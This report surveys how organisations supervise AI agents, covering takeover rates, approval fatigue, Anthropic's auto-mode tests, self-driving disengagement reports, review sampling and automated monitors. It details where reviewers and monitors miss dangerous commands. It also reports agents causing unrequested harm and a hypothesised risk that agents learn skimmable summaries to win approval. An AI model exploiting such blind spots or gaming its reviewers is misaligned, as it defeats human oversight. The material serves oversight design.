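Only two of the listed reasons for interrupting, together accounting for 14% of interruptions, resemble a takeover. In these cases, the person had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. An organisation that treated every interruption as a takeover would greatly overstate how often people do the agent's work. Some of the agent's own stops are also weak evidence of its ability. Requests for access made up 12% of these stops, and supplying the right credentials in advance could prevent many of them.

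The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but adds that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To find out whether it does, someone would have to check whether the questions changed the results.

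On the public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Close supervision was also common in Pan and colleagues' survey, where 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Anthropic describes its API percentages as upper bounds. When its staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. However, Anthropic could not see whether customers later reviewed an agent's work in their own systems. "Involvement" is therefore a broad measure of whether a person seemed to be taking part around the time of a tool call, and doesn't establish that anyone checked the call.

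Within Anthropic, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than the fall in interventions alone, but Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the doubling applies only to the hardest ones. The study covers one company's models, and its most detailed findings come from programming, where work is unusually easy to check, so people's habits may differ in other fields.

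### What has changed since the February study

Anthropic's June study of expertise covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It measured who made the decisions, but did not update the interruption rate. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction from a user who appeared to be an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. A user may therefore intervene less because they gave better instructions at the start.

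A larger change came on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users on those plans no longer have to approve each action unless they have chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. At the time of the February study, users had to change the default to let the agent run without approvals. A newer figure for the share of sessions run without manual approval would mostly reflect how many people kept the new default, so it would not be comparable with the rise from 20% to 40%.

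### Why a takeover rate falls

A falling takeover rate has at least four possible causes, and each needs its own check.

| Cause | Check (invented refund agent) |
|---|---|
| The agent has improved | Run the old and new versions on the same stored requests without help, and compare how many each gets right |
| The tasks have become easier | Compare takeover rates within each kind of request |
| People have become less attentive | Show them planted mistakes in a test and count how many they stop |
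| The agent has stopped asking | Give it requests it can't resolve alone and count how often it asks for help |

The trigger field helps narrow down why interventions have fallen. Inattentive employees will start fewer interventions, but their inattention has no direct effect on how often the agent asks for help. If the agent has stopped asking, only the agent-started count falls. If the rule-started count falls, the likely causes are a different mix of requests or a change to a rule.

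The mix of requests can change the takeover rate considerably. Suppose 2,000 of the invented agent's weekly requests involve damaged goods, and people take over 12.5% of those and 1.25% of the other 8,000. That is 250 + 100 = 350 takeovers. If damage claims then halve to 1,000 and other requests rise to 9,000, takeovers fall to about 238, although nothing about the agent or the staff has changed. The retailer can correct for this by applying the new week's two rates to the old week's mix, which gives 350 again.

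OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a similar breakdown for agents that work for its own researchers. It groups tasks by how long a person would need, and reports success and intervention rates for each group. Over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one intervention. An overall success rate would hide how much the agents depended on help with longer tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine, and their intervention rate may differ.

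To test whether employees are paying attention, the retailer could mix 20 planted mistakes into a training queue that looks like the live one but can't make payments. If employees stop 18 of them in spring and 11 in autumn, a fall in the takeover rate over the same period is probably not good news. The sample is small, so the retailer should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about individual employees.

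A test of whether an agent has stopped asking for help needs requests where asking is the only correct response. The retailer could write 100 requests that omit the order number and match two purchases. If the old version asks for help with 90 of them and the new version with 60, the new version is guessing on 30 more requests. About half of those guesses may be right, so measuring completion alone would understate the problem.

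Several causes can operate at once. A new version of the agent may be better at reading receipts and also less likely to ask for help when it needs it. The retailer will find both changes only if it runs both checks.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California has a longer history of judging automation by how often people take over. From 2014, it required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern, which the state called a "disengagement". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, which covered switching off the self-driving mode either after the technology detected a failure or because safety required it. In a car with a test driver, the second reason depended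 on that driver's judgement.

The reports covered only part of the driving. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they excluded private roads, simulations, testing in other states and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered just over 9 million test miles. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

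The department also says that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and the definition helps to explain why. Two companies could have identical software but test it differently. One might test on quiet suburban roads and tell its drivers to take over only if a crash seems likely, while the other tests in a city centre and tells them to take over whenever they are unsure. The second company would report far more disengagements per mile, although its cars are no worse and its drivers are more careful. It could improve its figures by moving to easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer, but waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

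California replaced disengagement reports with other measures on 28 April 2026. Some of the new rules took effect immediately and others are being phased in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| What companies must report | Definition | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and a test driver takes over | Cars with a driver |
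| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | Total distance | Testing and deployment |

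Companies must also report crashes under both kinds of permit. A takeover made out of caution, when nothing has malfunctioned, no longer counts as a failure. The car's sensors can measure hard braking, so that figure does not depend on anyone's decision to step in. The invented retailer could use a similar measure, such as the number of refunds the agent issues and then cancels within ten minutes. Differences in roads and traffic still affect the new figures, so comparing companies remains difficult.

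The immobilisation reports resemble a good takeover log. They must include how long the car stood still before a person drove it, what the company tried first, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. The last item matters because one cause can stop many cars. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. In 2023, activists immobilised cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The refund agent's log should likewise show when one outage or one group of customers causes many takeovers.

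### Meta's human callers and hidden takeovers

Self-driving tests record a human takeover as a problem, but in some products a takeover is a way of finishing the task, and the user may not know it happened. In September 2026, Meta tested human callers for Muse, an AI agent that can phone US businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. Meta enabled the feature for half of its employees, which let Muse pass a request to a contractor who made the call, according to internal company posts described in the Reuters report *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, published in The Business Times.

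A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate of calls to between 95% and 98% in some tests, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an internal post describing "a human agent layer for calls to get completed", and reports that it was unclear how often calls went to people. Without knowing what share of calls people handled, nobody can work out Muse's own success rate from the rate for all calls.

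When human callers take over an agent's failed calls, they can hide large changes in its performance. Suppose a calling agent completes 60% of its calls and passes every failure to a person, who completes 96% of those. The service completes 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.96 = 98.4% of calls. If the agent improves and completes 80% by itself, the service's rate rises only to 99.2%. The agent's failure rate has halved, but the service's completion rate has changed by less than one percentage point. The agent could likewise become much worse before users noticed, and the company would see the change mainly in the cost of its contractors.

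Some of the agent's failures may have little to do with its ability. One Meta employee said an insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was an AI. A person would do better on such a call even if the agent could have handled the conversation perfectly. The takeover log should therefore record "the business refused an automated caller" as a separate reason for takeover.

The test also raised privacy concerns. Koebler reports that one tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call, and worried about the information they had shared. The vice-president acknowledged that starting without proper disclosure had been a mistake and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the test was meant to gather feedback and that the company would release the feature only with proper disclosures. A field recording what the person saw would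 help a company tell users which of their details a contractor had seen.

Google's Duplex, an earlier system for making phone calls, also shows why the denominator matters. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that, according to Google in 2019, a person started roughly a quarter of Duplex calls, and 15% of the calls that the AI started needed human intervention. A person was therefore involved in about 36% of all calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15), and the AI handled about 64% alone. Subtracting only the 15% would overstate the AI's share as 85%, because that rate excludes the calls that people started.

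A company can avoid this confusion by recording who completed each task. Zhong and Zhu use separate labels for verified successes that an agent achieved autonomously and those that depended on human help. If the invented retailer counted all 350 takeovers as completed requests, its claimed completion rate would rise from 94% to 97.5%, although the agent had done no more work. If employees decided all 350 correctly, 8,940 customers, or 89.4%, got the right result. The agent completed at most 8,590 of those requests by itself, and fewer if employees approved or corrected any of them along the way.

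## Why people cannot review every action, and how to choose what they review

People took over only about a fifth of the invented agent's runs that needed them. Few organisations have enough staff to respond by having people approve every action. An organisation running 200 agents that each take 60 actions an hour would have 12,000 actions to review every hour. At 30 seconds each, that is 100 hours of work, so it would need 100 reviewers working without pause, one for every two agents.

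The hypothetical refund agent takes about 300,000 steps a week. At 30 seconds per step, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, or the full working week of about 63 people. Reviewing only one action per run, such as the final payment or refusal, would take 83 hours, or the working week of about two people. Choosing which actions to review therefore saves far more time than reviewing faster.

### Delay and missing context

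Even 100 reviewers would be too few, because actions don't arrive at an even pace. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, where requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait is:

```
average wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)
```

If each review takes 30 seconds and a reviewer spends half their time reviewing, each action waits 30 seconds on average. The average wait rises to 4.5 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to about 50 minutes at 99%. Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, but if the reviewers are busy 100% of the time, the queue grows without limit, however large the team is.

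Waits for approval also add up within a run. The invented coffee-machine refund took 12 seconds, not counting its wait for approval. If a person had to approve every step of a 30-step run, the reviews alone would take 15 minutes, even if a reviewer were always free.

Thirty seconds is enough to review an action only if the reviewer can see the information needed to judge it. A request to pay $40, for example, doesn't show whether the agent found the right order. Prompts for coding agents often have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. A user who approves a routine-looking command such as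 `python3 setup.py`, for instance, is approving whatever code the script contains.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common approval prompts are also the least informative, often just a raw command on one line. Previews of changes and summaries of plans are more informative, but products mostly show them for file edits and whole plans, not for individual commands.

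### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. A habituated reviewer may approve a refund without reading it. People often call this "approval fatigue" when the signal is a permission prompt. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias may read the refund and assume that the agent had a good reason for it.

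*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Even so, an organisation can't assume that people who check an agent's output carefully also check its actions.

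*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with all code.

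However, the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also need fewer comments, so this pattern fits both explanations.

Software that treats past approvals as instructions can also turn a tired reviewer's approvals into permanent permissions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they decide on permissions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a user who has approved the same command 20 times may just be tired. So the invented retailer should not raise its $100 limit just because employees have approved every recent refund of $120.

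Asking people to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules written by the participants blocked fewer actions beyond the agent's remit than approving each action or leaving the review to a model did. People had explicitly approved most of the actions beyond the agent's remit that went ahead.

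### Anthropic's comparison of people and an automated check

The largest published comparison is in Anthropic's August 2026 article announcing auto mode as the default in Claude Code. Users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users of the same product do push back when they have a choice they can understand. However, developers probably reject some safe plans because they prefer another design.

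Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people spot danger. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

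| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both auto mode and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where auto mode failed.

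People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also examined live sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

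### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain a change to it, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, responded to the article on his blog. He accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

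The testers worked in a study environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know which files matter, so they might catch more bad commands. But they also see prompts every day for months, which could make them less attentive than someone in a single paid session. The study can't show which effect is larger.

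The fall from 17% to 5% may be only partly due to fatigue. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts than those who read each one. If so, the later group would contain more careless people from the start. Anthropic could rule this out by choosing at random when each tester saw the dangerous command and comparing testers who completed equally long sessions. The article doesn't include the number of testers in each group.

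The live comparison is weaker, because flagged sessions are not a random sample and users chose how to supervise their agents. The result also depends on how often sessions of each kind are flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Anthropic's percentages would then give 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, which reverses the ranking. Without the real counts, nobody can calculate the rate of harm among all sessions.

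A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The August article gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. At the same rate, a check on the invented refund agent would wrongly block about 1,200 of its 300,000 steps a week and interrupt roughly one run in nine.

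The earlier post also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% and 89% figures also cannot be paired, because Anthropic measured them at different times on different commands and has changed the check since.

The evidence supports the claim that people who approve a long stream of individual commands catch few dangerous ones. It doesn't show that an automated check is better than an expert who reviews a few important decisions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the August article still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

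### How developers supervise agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. It describes four forms of oversight: developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, watch it work, and review the result.

The developers rarely watched an agent work. Most had divided their tasks into small pieces that the agent finished quickly, so they waited for the result. Those who did watch relied mostly on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When they found a mistake partway through, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer said he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

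Developers also found the agent's code harder to review than their own. One developer struggled to change a font size in code an agent had written. After each fix by the agent, developers felt they had to review all the code again because the fix might have changed other parts. They coped by using four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The agent departs from the plan |
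| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the faulty case |
| Skimming the result and the agent's summary | A small mistake looks like normal work |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer can't recognise the mistake |

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can check everything an agent does. The first matters most for an organisation that wants to replace many small approvals with approval of a plan. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users may judge plans well, but their approval covers the agent's actions only if the agent follows the plan. Software should therefore request approval again when the agent tries something outside the approved plan.

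Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents frequently, and most had well-funded employers and gave their agents small tasks. The interviews show what forms oversight can take but not how common each is, and people who supervise longer tasks may watch agents more closely. The researchers also asked about work before, during and after a run, which shaped the list of four forms.

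A small survey suggests that developers want fewer but better-timed interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) asked 21 experienced users of coding agents when they wanted to be consulted. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

### The argument that agent design weakens oversight

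Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents makes people less able to supervise them. They blame how companies design and use agents more than the people who supervise them.

The argument builds on what Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because they quickly produce long records of their work, then ask for approval at moments that fit the software's workflow. An employee who no longer decides refunds herself may eventually struggle to recognise a bad decision.

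Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or improve an agent, a tired reviewer's approval counts as much as a careful reviewer's. The agent could then learn to write confident, easy-to-skim summaries that win approval without scrutiny, which would weaken later reviews. The researchers present this as a risk and do not report observing it.

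They propose a range of remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents.

| Remedy | How the invented retailer could use it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | An employee records the refund she would give before she sees the agent's proposal |
| Batch review | She reviews the order, the policy decision and the payment together |
| Canaries (planted mistakes) | Staff add known errors to a test queue and count how many she stops |
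| Rotation | She spends part of each day deciding refunds without the agent |
| Audits | A colleague later checks some of her approvals against the payment ledger |
| Role separation | Her pay doesn't depend on how many refunds the agent completes |

Friction slows reviewers down. An employee who decides a refund before seeing the agent's answer has done the whole job herself, so the agent saves her little time. The extra work is easier to justify for a $2,000 refund than for a $40 one. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

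They answer three objections to their argument. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions during a plan that is already under way. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong and that tired people don't read them closely. The third is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, which they reject because nobody has yet shown that it can do so.

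The evidence that reviewers lose attention is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill. Anthropic's testers did worse within a single session, but this doesn't show that supervising agents for months makes people worse at their jobs. Much of the evidence on skill that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation or from AI used for tasks such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues also don't test their remedies on people supervising agents, so an organisation that adopts these remedies should measure whether reviewers catch more planted mistakes afterwards.

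### Why people should still approve some actions

The argument for human approval is much stronger for actions that are rare, hard to reverse or harmful when wrong, even if people miss most dangerous commands.

Rarity matters because a person who sees only five requests a day can spend ten minutes on each and is less likely to approve them by habit. Irreversibility matters because a review after the action can only discover the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article, warns that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work on agents. It also notes that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, so an organisation has to be selective.

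A simple calculation can help set the threshold. Approval is worth its cost when:

```
chance the action is wrong × share of mistakes the reviewer stops × loss from a mistake > cost of the review
```

Suppose a careful review of one of the invented agent's refunds takes five minutes and costs $3.33 in wages, and that reviewers stop half of the mistakes. About 8.6% of the agent's claimed completions are wrong. If a mistake costs the retailer the whole refund, reviewing a $40 refund saves $1.72 on average, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a $600 refund saves about $26. The break-even point is about $77, so the retailer could reasonably set a limit of $100 and review only refunds above it. If staff could cancel most payments until the end of the day, each mistake would cost less on average and the limit could be higher.

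This calculation leaves out some benefits of approval. An employee may know something that isn't in the agent's records, such as a legal dispute with the customer. A named person can also take responsibility for a decision in a way that an agent can't.

Having people approve rare actions still has to be tested. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers stopped only about one in six dangerous commands. Their results don't show how much better people do when they get few requests and have time to check them. If the retailer's employees stopped only 10% of mistakes instead of half, the break-even point would rise from $77 to about $387.

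### Singapore's advice on human oversight

IMDA says in the executive summary of version 1.5 of its framework that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". In section 2.2.2, it recommends that organisations choose checkpoints for human approval, train people to judge the requests, audit their decisions and add automated monitoring.

| Reason for a checkpoint | IMDA's examples | Invented refund agent |
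|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law | A refund above $100 |
| Irreversibility | Deleting data permanently, sending messages, making payments | Closing a customer's account |
| Unusual behaviour | Using a system outside the agent's normal work | Opening payroll records |
| A user's own limit | Purchases above an amount the user chose | A shop manager who wants to approve refunds on gift cards |

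An organisation needs to set thresholds to apply this list. If the invented retailer treated every payment or message as irreversible, people would have to approve something in nearly all of its 10,000 runs. At five minutes each, the approvals would take about 21 full-time employees.

IMDA also advises that approval requests should be short and state the risk, without long logs or raw data. A yes-or-no answer is enough for a simple action, but a person reviewing a plan may need to edit it, and the organisation can require a written reason for high-risk actions. If no one is available to approve an action, the software should refuse it by default. A refund, for example, would have to wait until someone approved it.

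Dayos, an IT company in one of IMDA's case studies, divided work between its agent and its engineers by scoring each type of IT request on how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

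In Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files ends with the session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. Permanent approvals reduce fatigue, but they carry the risk that Salerno and colleagues describe. To limit that risk, the agent asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones before. It also explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects.

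### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking the share of agent actions that human reviewers reject or change (the override rate) and how long reviewers take to respond. It warns that a low override rate may mean reviewers are approving everything, and that short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

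Both numbers are ambiguous. A reviewer who stops 90% of mistakes and never rejects a correct action overrides 9% of actions when one in ten is wrong. If the agent improves until one in fifty is wrong, her override rate falls to 1.8%, though she is just as careful. A colleague who stops only 20% of mistakes would have a rate of 2% with one action in ten still wrong. The retailer therefore can't tell from a low override rate alone whether the agent is making few mistakes or the reviewer is missing many.

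Response times can mislead in the other direction. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers approved more and commented less. The researchers suspect that the increase came from agents' code waiting longer in the queue, not from slower reading. Only the time spent deciding is useful here, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether it rises with the complexity of the request. An employee who spends eight seconds on both a $110 refund and a disputed $900 one probably isn't checking either request.

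Planted mistakes are a more direct test, but 20 are too few to judge one employee. If she stops 14 of them, her true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. Combining results from several employees gives a better estimate for the team. The test should also include correct refunds, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

### Dividing review time

An organisation can review actions at checkpoints, after alerts or at random. Suppose the invented retailer has two employees who can spend 80 hours a week between them on review. If each review takes five minutes, they can review 960 actions a week.

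| Type of review | Reviews a week (invented) | Hours | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 400 | 33 | Stop serious mistakes before they happen |
| Alerts | 260 | 22 | Find mistakes of kinds the retailer already looks for |
| Random audits | 300 | 25 | Estimate how often things go wrong, including in unexpected ways |

Checkpoints should come first, since no later review can undo an irreversible action. Alerts from automated monitors direct people to suspicious runs, so reviewing those runs is more likely to find mistakes than reviewing runs at random. But the retailer can't use these reviews to estimate how common mistakes are. If 100 of the 260 alerts point to real mistakes, it still doesn't know how many mistakes raised no alert.

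Only random audits can answer that question, but they are easy to neglect because most of them find nothing. The retailer should reserve hours for them so that a busy week of alerts doesn't use up the time. After the runs finish, software should select some at random from all 10,000, including those a person approved. If employees choose the runs, they may pick short or interesting ones.

The retailer can audit risky groups more heavily if it corrects for this when estimating the overall mistake rate. Suppose 1,000 of the invented runs involve damaged electronics, and staff audit 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,000. They find 45 mistakes in the first group (30%) and 9 in the second (6%). The raw share is 54 out of 300, or 18%, but this gives the smaller group too much weight. The estimate for all runs is 1,000 × 30% + 9,000 × 6% = 840 mistakes, or 8.4%.

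### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose the retailer also looks for a rarer and more serious problem, a refund sent to the wrong person, and finds none in 300 random runs. This doesn't mean that none occurred. If a share p of all runs have the problem, the chance that n random runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

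```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. The result is called the "rule of three". With 300 clean runs, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%, so up to 100 of the invented agent's 10,000 weekly runs could still have sent money to the wrong person. If the true rate were higher than 1%, a sample of 300 runs would be clean less than 5% of the time.

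| Clean random reviews | Upper limit on the rate | Runs affected per 10,000 | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 hours |

To show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean reviews, three times the agent's weekly runs. One person would need more than a year to complete them. At 300 reviews a week, they would take 100 weeks. The retailer could combine the results only if the agent, its tools and its customers stayed much the same throughout. After a major update, the earlier reviews might no longer apply.

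If the 300 runs included one refund to the wrong person, the upper limit would rise to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%, which is roughly 160 runs a week.

The rule holds only if auditors recognise every case they see. If they notice only half, 300 clean reviews count as only 150, and the upper limit doubles to 2%. If they were no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the limit would be about 7%. Tired auditors can therefore make an agent look safer than it is, and planted cases are as useful for testing audits as for testing approvals.

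The retailer can do better than the rule of three if it knows which runs can cause harm. Suppose its agent can pay the wrong person only when it sends money to a new account, which happens in 500 runs a week. Staff could check all 500 in about 42 hours instead of estimating from a sample. If a program first compared the name on each new account with the customer's name, staff would need to review only the mismatches and a random sample of the matches.

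## What automated monitors detect and what they miss

The name check on new accounts is a simple automated monitor. A program reads every payment, and staff review only those it flags. Monitors can process all 10,000 of the invented agent's weekly runs, which is more than people can read, but each kind of monitor produces different errors.

| | Fixed rules | Statistical detection | Models that read traces |
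|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A few fields from each event | The order, number and timing of steps, compared with past runs | The text and data in the trace, ideally with the policy |
| Decision | Does a stated condition hold? | How unusual is this run? | Does this run look wrong? |
| Output | An alert that names the rule | A score, with an alert above a threshold | A verdict with an explanation |
| Cost | Almost nothing per run once someone has written the rule | Almost nothing per run, plus a stock of past runs | From under a cent to several cents or more per run |
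| Speed | Milliseconds | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Typical error | Misses any failure that nobody wrote a rule for | Flags odd but correct runs and misses wrong runs that look normal | Accepts a false record that looks plausible |

### Fixed rules

The invented retailer could write rules that raise an alert when a refund exceeds the price paid, when one order receives two refunds, or when a payment is made without a prior identity check. A rule produces the same result every time it runs on the same data, and staff can see exactly why it raised an alert. If the retailer can describe a failure this precisely, it can often block the payment instead of reporting it afterwards.

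Rules work best on failures that leave an exact sign. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten kinds of fault in runs by five multi-agent systems, with 25 runs for each kind. One fault made an agent repeat a tool call, and all 25 of those runs contained at least three calls to the same tool with the same input, so a rule that counts identical calls would flag every one. The strongest language model in the study named a loop among its top three guesses in only two of them. Zhang and colleagues did not test any rules, so their results don't show how often this one would also flag healthy runs, in which an agent may repeat a search for a good reason.

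Broad rules do less well. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that read an agent's configuration before it runs and flag tools or permissions it doesn't need. On 1,187 configurations, the combined rules found 91% of the unneeded tools and permissions. Their F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.654, while flagging everything scored 0.601. These scores imply that about 51% of the rules' flags were right, compared with 43% when everything was flagged. On the configurations that both judged, a language model did slightly better than the rules, scoring 0.695 against their 0.648.

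### Learning what a normal run looks like

Statistical detection doesn't require anyone to describe a failure in advance. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a finite-state machine from an agent's stored runs. The machine maps the agent's behaviour as a set of states and the moves between them.

1. It reduces each message or tool call to a short label, such as `find_order`.
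2. It arranges the runs in a tree, where runs that begin with the same labels share a branch.
3. It merges all points in the tree that runs reached through the same label. Every `find_order` becomes one state, so an agent that searches, edits and searches again makes a loop.
4. It drops any move that occurred only once, unless that move is the only way out of a state.

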